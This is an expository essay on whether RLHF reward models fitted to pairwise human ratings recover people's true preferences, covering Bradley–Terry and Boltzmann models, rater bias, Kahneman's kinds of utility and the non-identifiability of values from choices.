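# Whether reward models fitted to human ratings recover true preferences under bounded rationality

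## How a reward model is fitted to human choices

A reward model gives each output of an AI system a score. To fit one, developers show raters pairs of outputs, record which output they pick in each pair, and adjust the model until the differences between its scores predict those choices. They then train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

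Raters have limited time, knowledge and self-control, so what they pick can differ from what they want. Whether the reward model's scores reflect what they want or only what they pick depends partly on how people err and partly on what one means by "want".

### From a label to a trained system

The method took its modern form when Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which clip was better. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to judge a pair. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach new behaviours, such as a backflip, without anyone having to define them in code.

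The recipe for language models has three steps, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) documents one instance well. First, about 40 hired contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using some 13,000 prompts. Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the system's outputs from best to worst for each of 33,000 prompts. Each pair of outputs in a ranking yields a label, meaning one recorded choice between the two, so a ranking of four yields six labels and a ranking of nine yields 36. The team fitted a reward model to these labels. Third, the system answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the system towards higher-scoring answers. The algorithm also applied a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained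 system.

That last step uses no human labels. The contractors' preferences affect the trained system only through the scores, so training also optimizes for any errors in those scores.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference labels are used where answers can't be checked in this way. They are also relative, and Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative shown.

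### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn labels into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the score of output A. The model sets the probability that a rater picks A over B to

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of picking A, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap equals the log-odds of picking A. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work on the same principle, since the difference between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

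Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. For each label the procedure computes the logistic loss,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and it adjusts the reward model to make the average loss small. If the chosen output already leads by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31, and the adjustment is correspondingly larger. In practice the reward model is itself a language model with its last layer replaced by one that puts out a single number, so it can also score outputs that no rater has compared.

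As a running example, suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. Answer A confidently and fluently says yes, which is wrong. Answer B correctly says that they probably are not, and explains the risk with a few qualifications. A rater who has one minute and no knowledge of pharmacology compares the two. Suppose that over many such comparisons the rater picks the confident answer 73% of the time. The average loss is then smallest where σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.73, so the fitting procedure, working as designed, gives the wrong answer a reward that is higher by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

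The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so the zero point is a convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the answers their contractors wrote averaged zero.

The formula also restricts how choice probabilities can fit together, and real raters' choices may not follow that restriction. If A beats B 73% of the time (a score gap of 1) and B beats C 88% of the time (a gap of 2), the gap between A and C is 3, so A has to beat C 95% of the time. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyze how the fitted scores depend on the choice probabilities. If some set of scores can reproduce the probabilities, and the reward model is flexible enough to express those scores, the fit recovers them given unlimited data. If no set can, the fit settles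 on the nearest approximation, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. Neither result requires the scores to represent anything in the rater's mind.

### Choices as evidence of value

Treating a model that predicts choices as a measure of value is an idea from economics, where inferring what people value from what they choose is called revealed preference. The inference is appealing because choices, unlike wants, can be observed. Inverse reinforcement learning also infers what an agent values from what it does. But a choice gives direct evidence only of how much weight an outcome had in the choice (its decision utility), which can differ from how good the outcome feels to live through (its experienced utility). Lambert cites work in development economics that compares inferring value from choices to deriving an "ought" from an "is".

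A strict reading of revealed preference also has trouble explaining inconsistent raters, since someone who picks A over B on Monday and B over A on Tuesday seems to prefer each to the other. The usual solution is to allow that people make mistakes. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people "satisfice", meaning they take an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Bounded rationality is the general term for choosing with limited time, attention, knowledge and computing ability.

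Reward learning puts this into mathematics as Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with errors that shrink as the gap in value grows. For two options with values v(A) and v(B),

P(A over B) = σ(β · (v(A) − v(B))).

The parameter β measures the rater's rationality. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and as β grows the rater comes closer to always picking the better option. Setting β = 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model again, and is the usual choice according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The labels alone don't determine the true β. A fitted reward gap of 1 could come from a careful rater (β = 2) for whom the two options differ by half a unit, or from a careless one (β = 0.5) for whom they differ by two units.

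Why this formula and not another? Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it from Simon's idea. Suppose all that is known about a rater is the average shortfall: how much value the rater loses, per choice, compared with always picking the best option. Many patterns of choice have the same average shortfall. Jeon and colleagues take the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that builds in no further information, and it turns out to be the Boltzmann formula, with a single β for each shortfall. If the two options differ by 1, a shortfall of 0.27 corresponds to β = 1 and a shortfall of 0.5 to coin-flipping. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes another route to the same formula: it is the best policy for an agent that starts out indifferent between its options and can spend only a limited effort on finding out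 which is better. (A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation.)

Jeon and colleagues conclude that bounded rationality in Simon's sense and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, which seems too strong. The derivation assumes we know nothing about a rater's mistakes except how much value they lose on average. But we know quite a lot about human mistakes, and much of it concerns their direction. In the medicine example, suppose the correct answer is worth 1 more to the rater. A rater who picks it only 27% of the time falls short by 0.73 on average, which is worse than flipping a coin, and the matching β is −1. No positive β can produce a rater who picks the worse option more than half the time. A developer who assumes a positive β can therefore account for the labels only by scoring the wrong answer higher.

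### Random and systematic error

Some errors, such as misreading a line or clicking the wrong button, are as likely to favour output A as output B. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, however large the difference between the clips. These errors pull the percentage of choices for each output towards 50. At that rate, a true 73% becomes about 71%, and the fitted gap falls from 1 to 0.88 if nobody corrects for the errors. The order of the two outputs doesn't change, and enough labels will reveal it.

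Pooling raters also helps. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), single labelers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest, which is roughly what Boltzmann rationality predicts if the hard comparisons were between summaries of similar value. Their agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Some of the disagreement was evidently not a fixed difference in taste, though discussion can also make people agree without making them right.

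When most people make the same error, collecting more ratings doesn't remove the bias and only makes the estimate of it more precise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a famous example of such an error from psychology. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and most of them then judge it more probable that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. The first cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues argue that a fixed β treats errors like this as uniform noise.

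Pooling raters' choices by majority vote can make the error worse. If three independent raters each pick the confident answer about the medicines 73% of the time, their majority picks it 82% of the time, and the fitted gap grows from 1 to about 1.5. Pooling reduces error only if each rater is right more often than not, and these raters are usually wrong.

### When comparisons are enough

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked which features of a reward function are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of a given kind would determine them uniquely. They considered the favourable case of raters who compare whole sequences of events, see everything that happens in them, and choose according to the Boltzmann model with a known β. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive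 You*, conclude that these raters' choice probabilities determine the total value of every possible sequence up to one additive constant, and therefore the best policy.

In the proof, unlimited comparisons give the exact probability of each choice. Each value of σ comes from exactly one input, so a probability of 73% implies a gap of 1, and 88% implies a gap of 2. Dividing these gaps by β gives the differences in value between sequences. If any one sequence is assigned the value zero, these differences determine the values of all the others. The choice of zero point is arbitrary, but changing it shifts the expected value of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. The comparisons may not determine how a sequence's total value divides among its steps, but finding the best policy in that environment doesn't require knowing this.

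The result depends on the raters' mistakes. A rater who never erred would reveal only the order of the sequences. Suppose the rater prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent must choose between a safe action that leads to B and a gamble with equal chances of A and C. If A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 0, the safe action is better, because the gamble is worth 1.5 on average. If B is worth 1 instead, the gamble is better, even though the order is the same. Boltzmann errors provide the missing information because their frequency depends on the difference in value between the two sequences being compared.

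Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data, and they expect real data to depart from the assumed form. Lang and colleagues say Boltzmann rationality is false in practice, but they call it optimistic because real raters should cause at least as many problems. They add that learning both how a person chooses and what that person values requires further assumptions.

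### Three senses of "recover"

People who say that a reward model recovers preferences may mean any of three things, and the medicine example pulls them apart.

The weakest claim about a reward model is that it predicts people's choices. Early reward models already did this fairly well. Ouyang and colleagues' models predicted the choices of the contractors they were fitted to 72.4% of the time, and those of contractors left out of the fitting 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so there was little apparent room for improvement. By this standard, a gap of 1 in favour of the wrong answer about the medicines is a complete success, because it correctly predicts what raters choose.

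A stronger claim is that the model ranks outputs by how much the rater values them. By that standard, the same gap is a failure if the rater would prefer the correct answer, and no test against more labels from the same raters will reveal it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper on RLHF, warned of this. Judging a system with the same pool of people who supplied its training labels shows that the system fits their evaluations, but not that those evaluations capture what matters.

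A developer usually needs training on the scores to produce a policy that serves the rater. A correct ranking does not guarantee this, as the gamble between A and C shows, and it is not always necessary. A reward model that misorders two terrible answers does no harm if the trained system would never give either. Errors near the top of the scale do the most harm, because training steers the system towards high-scoring answers. When the confident answer scores higher by 1, the system learns to tell people that the two medicines are safe.

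Fitting a reward model also involves choosing whose ratings to use. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors judged answers to other people's prompts and had to guess what those people meant. Ouyang and colleagues therefore claim alignment only to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers.

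## What a true preference could be: decision utility, experienced utility and informed preference

Stated preferences are only one candidate for what people want. What a person chooses, how they experience it, how they remember it and what they would choose with better information can all differ.

### Kinds of utility

Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Economists kept this meaning through the nineteenth century, then gradually began using the word for what they infer from choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call Bentham's notion experienced utility and the modern one decision utility, and argue that the two can differ.

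Their example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. The left one gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast, but he forgets by the next morning, so he is indifferent between the toasters. The two have equal decision utility for him, although the left one has much lower experienced utility. A reward model would give both toasters the same score, however many of his choices it was fitted to.

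Most outcomes last longer than a moment, so Kahneman and colleagues need some further terms:

- Instant utility is how good or bad a person feels at one moment, as the person reports it at the time or as physiological measurements indicate.
- Remembered utility is how good or bad the person later judges the whole episode to have been.
- Predicted utility is how good or bad the person expects an episode to feel.
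- Total utility is the value of the whole episode, calculated from the moment-by-moment record of instant utility.

People can report the first three. Total utility is a calculation, and its rules embody a view about how moments ought to count.

### Adding up moments

Write u(t) for instant utility at time t, with zero for a feeling that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Kahneman and colleagues propose three axioms. Adding a neutral stretch to an episode leaves its total utility unchanged. Raising instant utility at any moment never lowers the total. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole. They prove that, given some technical conditions, the axioms hold if and only if total utility ranks episodes by

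∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where v is a function that never decreases and has v(0) = 0.

The function v corrects for the rating scale. A rating of −5 is worse than one of −3, but we can't tell how much worse from the numbers alone. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, uses an example to show how duration can be used to work this out. If one minute at −5 is as bad as two minutes at −3, then v(−5) must be twice v(−3). If equal differences in ratings already represent equal differences in feeling, v is unnecessary, and total utility is the area under the curve of instant utility.

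The proof starts by dividing an episode into equal pieces. The replacement axiom implies that if one piece is better than another, it stays better whatever comes before or after it. Because of this property, called separability, the total can be written as a sum with one term for each piece. By the axiom about neutral stretches, a bad minute and a neutral hour have the same total in either order, so every term is the same function. As the pieces shrink, the sum becomes the integral.

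Kahneman and colleagues also assume time neutrality, meaning that an hour at a given level of feeling counts the same whenever it happens. Total utility therefore depends only on how long a person spends at each level. Economists usually allow people to give the distant future less weight, since someone deciding today sees next year from a distance. Kahneman and colleagues reply that nobody calculates total utility from the standpoint of a particular day. They add that discounting the future favours acts with immediate benefits and long-term harms, including many self-destructive ones.

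### Choosing more pain

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested whether people remember an episode by adding up its moments, in which case remembered and total utility would agree. In the study, 32 male students held a hand in painfully cold water for a short trial and a long one. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began the same way, then continued for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to about 15°C, which still hurt, but less for most students. The students rated their discomfort throughout from 0 to 14 and afterwards chose which trial to repeat.

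The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus 30 seconds more, yet 22 of the 32 students (69%) chose to repeat it. In a second run without the moment-by-moment reports, 24 of 37 chose the long trial. The milder ending seems to explain the choice. Among the 21 students whose discomfort fell by two points or more in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11.

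Participants' choices closely followed which trial they remembered as less uncomfortable (a correlation of 0.80) and had little to do with how long they thought the trials had lasted (0.16). Most remembered the long trial as the less uncomfortable one, though 17 of the 32 correctly judged it to be longer. One student, comparing the durations afterwards, muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense". Enjoyment of the cold or of the relief afterwards doesn't explain why participants chose the long trial, because all of them took their hands out quickly when they were allowed to, and the relief was stronger after the short trial.

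Kahneman and colleagues explain this with the peak-end rule: people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last one. The episode's length has little or no effect, which psychologists call duration neglect. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate the rule with an earlier experiment in which people judged written records of someone else's discomfort. Each number below is a discomfort rating from 0 to 10 that covers five minutes.

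| | Short episode: 2, 5, 8 | Long episode: 2, 5, 8, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total discomfort (rating × minutes) | 75 | 95 |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 6 |
| Average of all ratings | 5 | 4.75 |

The long episode has 20 more units of discomfort, but people judged it much less unpleasant. Under the peak-end rule, adding pain milder than the current ending improves the memory, however long the added pain lasts. Adding an hour at 4, instead of five minutes, would raise the total discomfort to 315 and leave the peak-end average at 6.

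The same pattern appears in a study of colonoscopy patients that the 1997 paper describes. The peak-end average of the patients' pain ratings correlated at 0.67 with their later ratings of the procedure. The correlation for duration was 0.03, although the procedures varied widely in length. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a later randomized trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Nobody told the patients which group they were in.

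Pain in the final minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 in the extended group and 2.5 in the other group, while the worst pain was about 8 in both. Afterwards, the extended group rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 in the other group. Over about the next five years, 53% of the extended group returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the other group. Chance could easily produce this difference in return rates, which became statistically significant only when the researchers adjusted for patients' histories, their reasons for the procedure and its findings. The trial is good evidence that a milder ending makes people remember the procedure as less unpleasant, but much weaker evidence that it changes what they do later.

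The evidence for duration neglect is stronger than the evidence that the peak and the end have a special role. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end average and later evaluations, and essentially no effect of duration. But the plain average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well. This makes little difference to the reversal in the table, which arises because people average the moments, whereas total utility is their sum. Someone who judges episodes by their plain average will also prefer the long one.

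The evidence also comes mostly from short episodes. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) states that the influence of the peak and the end weakens over weeks. It also describes a study in which the duration-weighted average of people's feelings best predicted how they evaluated a whole day, and endings hardly mattered.

Neglecting duration is often not a mistake. In *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"*, Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein (2000) agree that "how painful was your colonoscopy?" is a question about the worst moment, and that people do weigh duration when something draws their attention to it. For example, someone choosing between a five-day first-class cruise and a two-week tourist-class cruise will think about the length. It can make sense to remember how good a cruise was per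 day and consider the number of days when booking the next one.

Ariely and Loewenstein think duration neglect leads to bad choices only when people don't know how long the next episode will last, can't control its length, and could have predicted it from the last one, a combination they consider rare. Kahneman thinks the problem is more common, because people meet experiences one at a time and later choose by whether they remember liking them. Kahneman's worry seems more relevant to rating AI outputs, because a rater who compares two long conversations from memory gets no reminder of how much of each was tedious.

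### Objections to experienced utility

One objection to using total utility as the standard is that nobody can measure feelings. Kahneman and colleagues reply that psychologists measure loudness and warmth, which are just as private, and that reported intensity grows with the physical stimulus in a similar way from person to person. In the colonoscopy study, an observer estimated the pain of 53 patients who gave no ratings during the procedure. The peak-end average of those estimates correlated at 0.71 with what the patients said later. This is good evidence that others can gauge strong physical pain, but weaker evidence that different sorts of feeling can be compared. Mitrouchev doubts that one scale from bad to good can capture eating chocolate while sad. He also worries that the neutral point moves. A person who becomes rich enough for caviar may get less pleasure from tuna, and it is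 hard to tell whether the pleasure has changed or the way the person uses the scale.

Separability allows the order of events to matter through its effects on how the person feels. The axiom only rules out giving order any further weight once the ratings include those effects. In Mitrouchev's example, John rates a football game at 6 and the beer after it at 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks the beer first, he rates it at 5 and then rates running around on a full stomach at −3, for a total of 2. The totals can differ without violating separability because the two orders produce different feelings. Kahneman and colleagues make the same point with a strenuous afternoon walk, whose appeal depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or at a computer.

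Under that defence, the ratings must include every effect of an event on later feelings, which makes it hard to say where an episode ends. People look forward to a holiday for weeks and enjoy remembering it for years, so counting everything would mean following them for life. Some people would still reject the axiom because they think a life that goes from misery to happiness is better than one with the same feelings in reverse order, even though the moments in both lives add up to the same total.

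Time neutrality has a similar problem. Mitrouchev imagines someone who cares more about an evening at home with the cat than about a morning at work, and therefore gives the evening's feelings more weight. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a difference in timing alone is no reason to care less about a pain. He imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. Parfit's argument succeeds against preferences based on timing alone, but the person with the cat may give the evening more weight because it contains what they love.

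A deeper objection is that people want things other than feelings. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give its user any experience they liked while they floated in a tank. If only feelings mattered, everyone should plug in. Nozick thought people had good reasons to refuse, because they want to do things rather than only experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that nobody designed for them. Ordinary cases have the same structure, such as wanting to know about a partner's affair even though knowing will hurt. The objection therefore doesn't rest only on the machine, which people might refuse because they distrust it or dislike change.

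The theory in *Back to Bentham?* is compatible with most of this. Kahneman and colleagues say it applies only where a "separate value judgment" makes experienced utility a relevant standard. That judgment is easy to make for pain during a medical procedure. The theory gives a way to add up feelings, but it cannot show when feelings are what matters.

One proposed use of experienced utility is in public policy, as an alternative to relying on what people choose or say they would pay. Those answers depend on people's predictions of their own experience, which are often poor. The 1997 paper cites experiments in which people could not predict how their taste for ice cream, yogurt or music would change over a week of repeated consumption, and notes that most people are surprised to learn that paraplegics are not always miserable. Dolan and Kahneman, in *Interpretations of utility and their implications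 for the valuation of health*, conclude that decision utility is unlikely to yield meaningful data about the utility of different experiences. This is an argument for checking choices against experienced utility, and it holds even if other things matter too.

In 2005, Kahneman and the economist Robert Sugden examined experienced utility as a standard for policy and raised a difficulty that Mitrouchev quotes. People may regard their lives as a growing stock of memories, and memory is "more like a photograph album than a home movie". If so, the life with the most total happiness may not be the one with the best memories. In a 2018 interview, Kahneman said he had become convinced that people don't want to be happy in the sense of enjoying each moment, and that they care much more about being satisfied with their lives as they remember them.

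Mitrouchev takes this as a reason to return to decision utility. He argues that if remembered utility is what matters, and people choose what they remember as best, then their choices are a good guide. He also cites a study of British households in which choices and reported well-being agreed closely on average. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because reports of well-being are themselves judgements from memory, and agreement on average leaves room for systematic errors in particular kinds of choice. The argument also fails when people choose between things they have never tried, since they have no memory to consult. Raters of AI outputs are usually in this position, as they pick an answer without having lived with its consequences.

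### Informed preference

Another approach still holds that what is good for people depends on what they want, but corrects their wants for ignorance and bad reasoning. The economist John Harsanyi proposed in 1977 that a person's true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The philosopher Richard Brandt suggested a related test in 1979, based on whether a desire survives vivid and repeated exposure to the relevant information. Informed preferences can be about anything, so a well-informed person can consistently want to stay off Nozick's experience machine.

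The main objection to the informed-preference view is that a fully informed version of a person may be too different from the actual one. Someone learning chess needs a beginner's book, but would find it useless if they had a grandmaster's knowledge. Someone who had vividly absorbed every fact about digestion might lose the desire to eat out with friends. These preferences would count as informed, but the reasons behind them are alien to the person whose good is in question.

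The philosopher Peter Railton answered by asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want, if the informed self were about to take the actual self's place. This handles the chess book, since the grandmaster can see what a beginner needs. It helps less if learning all those facts would change what the person cares about most deeply, because the informed self might then give advice that the actual person would have good reason to reject.

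A second difficulty is that people's preferences can depend on how they get the information. In unpublished experiments that the 1997 paper mentions, people who compared descriptions of a short and a long painful episode side by side almost always chose the short one. The students who had been through both trials mostly chose the long one. Kahneman and colleagues note in the cold-water paper that personal experience normally counts as better knowledge than a description, so one could call either preference the informed one. They still regard the students' choice as a mistake. None of the students gave a reason for wanting the extra pain, and Kahneman and colleagues don't believe that a student offered a towel after 60 seconds would have turned it down. Their view seems right, but it depends on judging that comparing durations is a better way to reason than consulting one's memory.

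Doctors would face the same problem if they prolonged procedures to improve patients' memories of them. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule*, argues that doctors should tell patients about the added pain because patients would probably consider the decision to add it important. But telling them might undo the effect on their memories, and nobody has tested whether it would.

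### Which answer about the medicines is better?

The same disagreements arise over the two answers about the medicines. Suppose that a user who follows the confident answer A takes both medicines. In nine cases out of ten they happen to do no harm, and the user has two good days at +2. In the tenth case the user has a bad reaction and spends ten days at −6. A user who follows the correct answer B takes only one of the medicines, which works less well, and has two days at +1. All other days are neutral. (These numbers are invented for the arithmetic.)

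The expected total utility of A is 0.9 × (2 × 2) + 0.1 × (10 × −6) = −2.4, and that of B is 2, so B is better by this standard.

Remembered utility favors A instead if users follow the peak-end rule, though it is less certain that they do for episodes that last days. The feelings in each case are constant, so the average of peak and end equals their level. A has an expected remembered utility of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−6) = 1.2, and B has 1. The rule ignores duration, so the bad reaction counts the same in memory whether it lasts one day or ten.

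Answer A is also more pleasant to read, if a fluent yes is reassuring and a warning is worrying. It has higher predicted utility too, because a rater who believes it expects two days at +2. But someone who knew the odds would presumably want answer B. Railton's amendment helps here because a user who already knew the pharmacology wouldn't need B's explanation, but would want their uninformed self to read it.

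Now suppose the bad reaction happens in only one case in a hundred. The expected total utility of A rises to 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × (−60) = 3.36, which is higher than B's 2. A user might still prefer B after learning all this, because they want to know the truth about what they are taking and to decide for themselves whether to run the risk.

| Candidate for the true preference | Bad reaction in 1 case in 10 | Bad reaction in 1 case in 100 |
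|---|---|---|
| Decision utility when rating | A | A |
| Experienced utility while reading | A | A |
| Predicted utility | A | A |
| Remembered utility (peak-end rule) | A | A |
| Total utility over the following days | B | A |
| Informed preference of a user who values the truth | B | B |

A reward model is fitted to estimate the first row, where the gap of 1 in favour of A measures how strongly people favoured A when they had a minute to decide. Developers can tell raters to pick the answer that will serve the user best in the long run. That may change what raters try to predict, but the label still records a choice based on what the rater knew at the time.

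Developers could target a different kind of preference by collecting different data, for instance by asking users again once they know how things turned out. This still assumes that users have settled preferences, which some psychologists doubt.

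## Why choices alone cannot separate values from biases

Even if raters have settled preferences, their choices depend on both what they value and how they get from those values to a choice, and neither can be observed directly. Inferring their values from their choices therefore requires some knowledge of how they choose. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that the choices themselves cannot provide this knowledge, and argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't provide it either.

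### A person as a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using two functions. The reward R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person values it. The planner p turns a reward into a policy, and it contains all of the person's reasoning, ignorance, habits and biases. The person's behaviour is the policy π = p(R).

An observer has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R from the person's policy π, which is like trying to identify two numbers from their product. Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as they can by assuming that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer would add nothing. They call a pair (p, R) compatible with the person if p(R) = π.

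Researchers already knew of two other ambiguities. The first is that the zero point and scale of the rewards are arbitrary, which is harmless. The second is that several different rewards can explain the same behaviour in one environment, but watching a perfectly rational person in enough environments would distinguish them. The ambiguity between planner and reward can remain no matter how many environments the observer sees.

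### Every reward fits every behaviour

By the first theorem, for any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. One such planner produces π whatever the reward, which proves the theorem. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward.

A planner that ignores its reward looks like a cheat, and Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. But less peculiar planners create the same problem in the medicine example, where the log-odds of picking the confident wrong answer A over the correct answer B are 1. Let d be how much more a rater values A than B, let β be the rationality parameter, and let b be a push towards A that has nothing to do with its value. Suppose that

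log-odds of picking A = β · d + b.

Every combination of numbers that makes the right-hand side equal 1 predicts the same labels. Here are four.

| Reading of the rater | d | β | b | Answer the rater values more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values accuracy, but a confident tone sways the choice | −1 | 1 | 2 | B |
| Values a confident tone and chooses accordingly | 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Values nothing and picks A out of habit | 0 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
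| Values error and chooses perversely, but tone sways the choice | 1 | −1 | 2 | A |

The fourth rater wants the wrong answer, tries to pick the correct one despite that preference, but picks the wrong one because it sounds confident. This account of a person is absurd, but it fits the labels as well as the other accounts do.

A developer could try to separate the readings by showing raters a correct and a wrong answer with the same tone. The first and fourth raters would each pick the correct answer 73% of the time, while the second and third would pick at random, so the experiment would not distinguish the first from the fourth. If raters did favour the correct answer, the second reading could easily be revised to fit by supposing that they value only tone but learned at school to pick correct answers by reflex. The experiment can establish that tone and accuracy both affect the choice,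 but not which is the value and which is the bias.

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model amounts to choosing the second reading, since it sets β to 1 and b to 0. Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a general version of this choice in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences. The logarithm of each action's probability can always be used as its reward, which fits the behaviour perfectly and makes it optimal. For the medicines, this gives the same gap of about 1 as the fitted reward model. Rawat and Rust warn that a model that fits perfectly in this way can still have the wrong rewards, and can then mispredict what people would do in changed circumstances.

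Their survey also shows that even if people maximize their expected rewards, as economists often assume, their choices aren't enough to identify the rewards, their beliefs about consequences and the weight they give to the future. With ten situations and three possible actions in each, the choice probabilities supply 20 independent numbers, but by Rawat and Rust's formula, there are 321 unknowns. Economists fill the gap with assumptions, for example that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Sometimes the assumptions are very safe. Researchers could infer what professional tennis players believe about their serves because the players presumably want to win. Raters of AI outputs seldom have such an obvious aim.

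### How costly a wrong guess could be

The regret of a policy is the value lost by following it instead of the best available one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. For any policy an AI system follows, there is some reward under which the policy's regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward.

Let R be the reward with the widest gap, M, between its best and worst policies. If the system's policy is in the lower half of this range, its regret under R is at least M/2. If it is in the upper half, its regret under −R is at least M/2, because the worst policy under R is the best under −R. Human behaviour is compatible with both R and −R, so whichever policy the system chooses, it cannot rule out a regret of at least M/2.

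For example, suppose a user values a correct answer at 1 and a wrong one at −1, or the other way round. A system that always answers correctly has a regret of 0 if the user values accuracy and 2 if the user values error. A system that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 in both cases, and no system can guarantee less.

This bounds the worst case but doesn't show how likely it is. Almost everyone would say that hardly any users value being wrong about their medicines. They are surely right, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this judgement doesn't come from the users' choices alone.

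### Three simple accounts of any person

Having too many hypotheses that fit the data is a common problem, and the usual remedy is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Infinitely many rules continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, but the simplest one gives 10. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. They then construct three pairs that they call degenerate:

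- In the indifferent pair, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner produces the person's behaviour regardless. The person wants nothing.
- In the greedy pair, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The person wants to do exactly what they do.
- In the anti-greedy pair, both signs are reversed. The person hates everything they do, and always picks the action with the lowest reward.

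All three are compatible with any policy by construction. The first two imply that nobody ever makes a mistake. In a talk about the result, Armstrong described the second as the theory that every decision in our lives is the best one we could have made.

These degenerate pairs are also simple. Given any compatible pair, including one that describes the person correctly, a short program can run the planner on the reward to obtain π, and another can turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. The extra length, c, is the same however complicated the person is, so each degenerate pair is at most c longer than the simplest compatible pair.

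A similar proof shows that an account of what somebody values is almost exactly as simple as an account on which they value the opposite. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its opposite. If (p, R) is compatible with a person, so is (−p, −R), and the two minus signs add very little length. The fourth reading of the medicine rater reverses the first in this way.

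None of this proves that a simplicity prior favours a degenerate pair over a reasonable one (one that fits human judgements about when people are being rational), because both might be close to the minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that reasonable pairs are well above the minimum, and they give three arguments for this.

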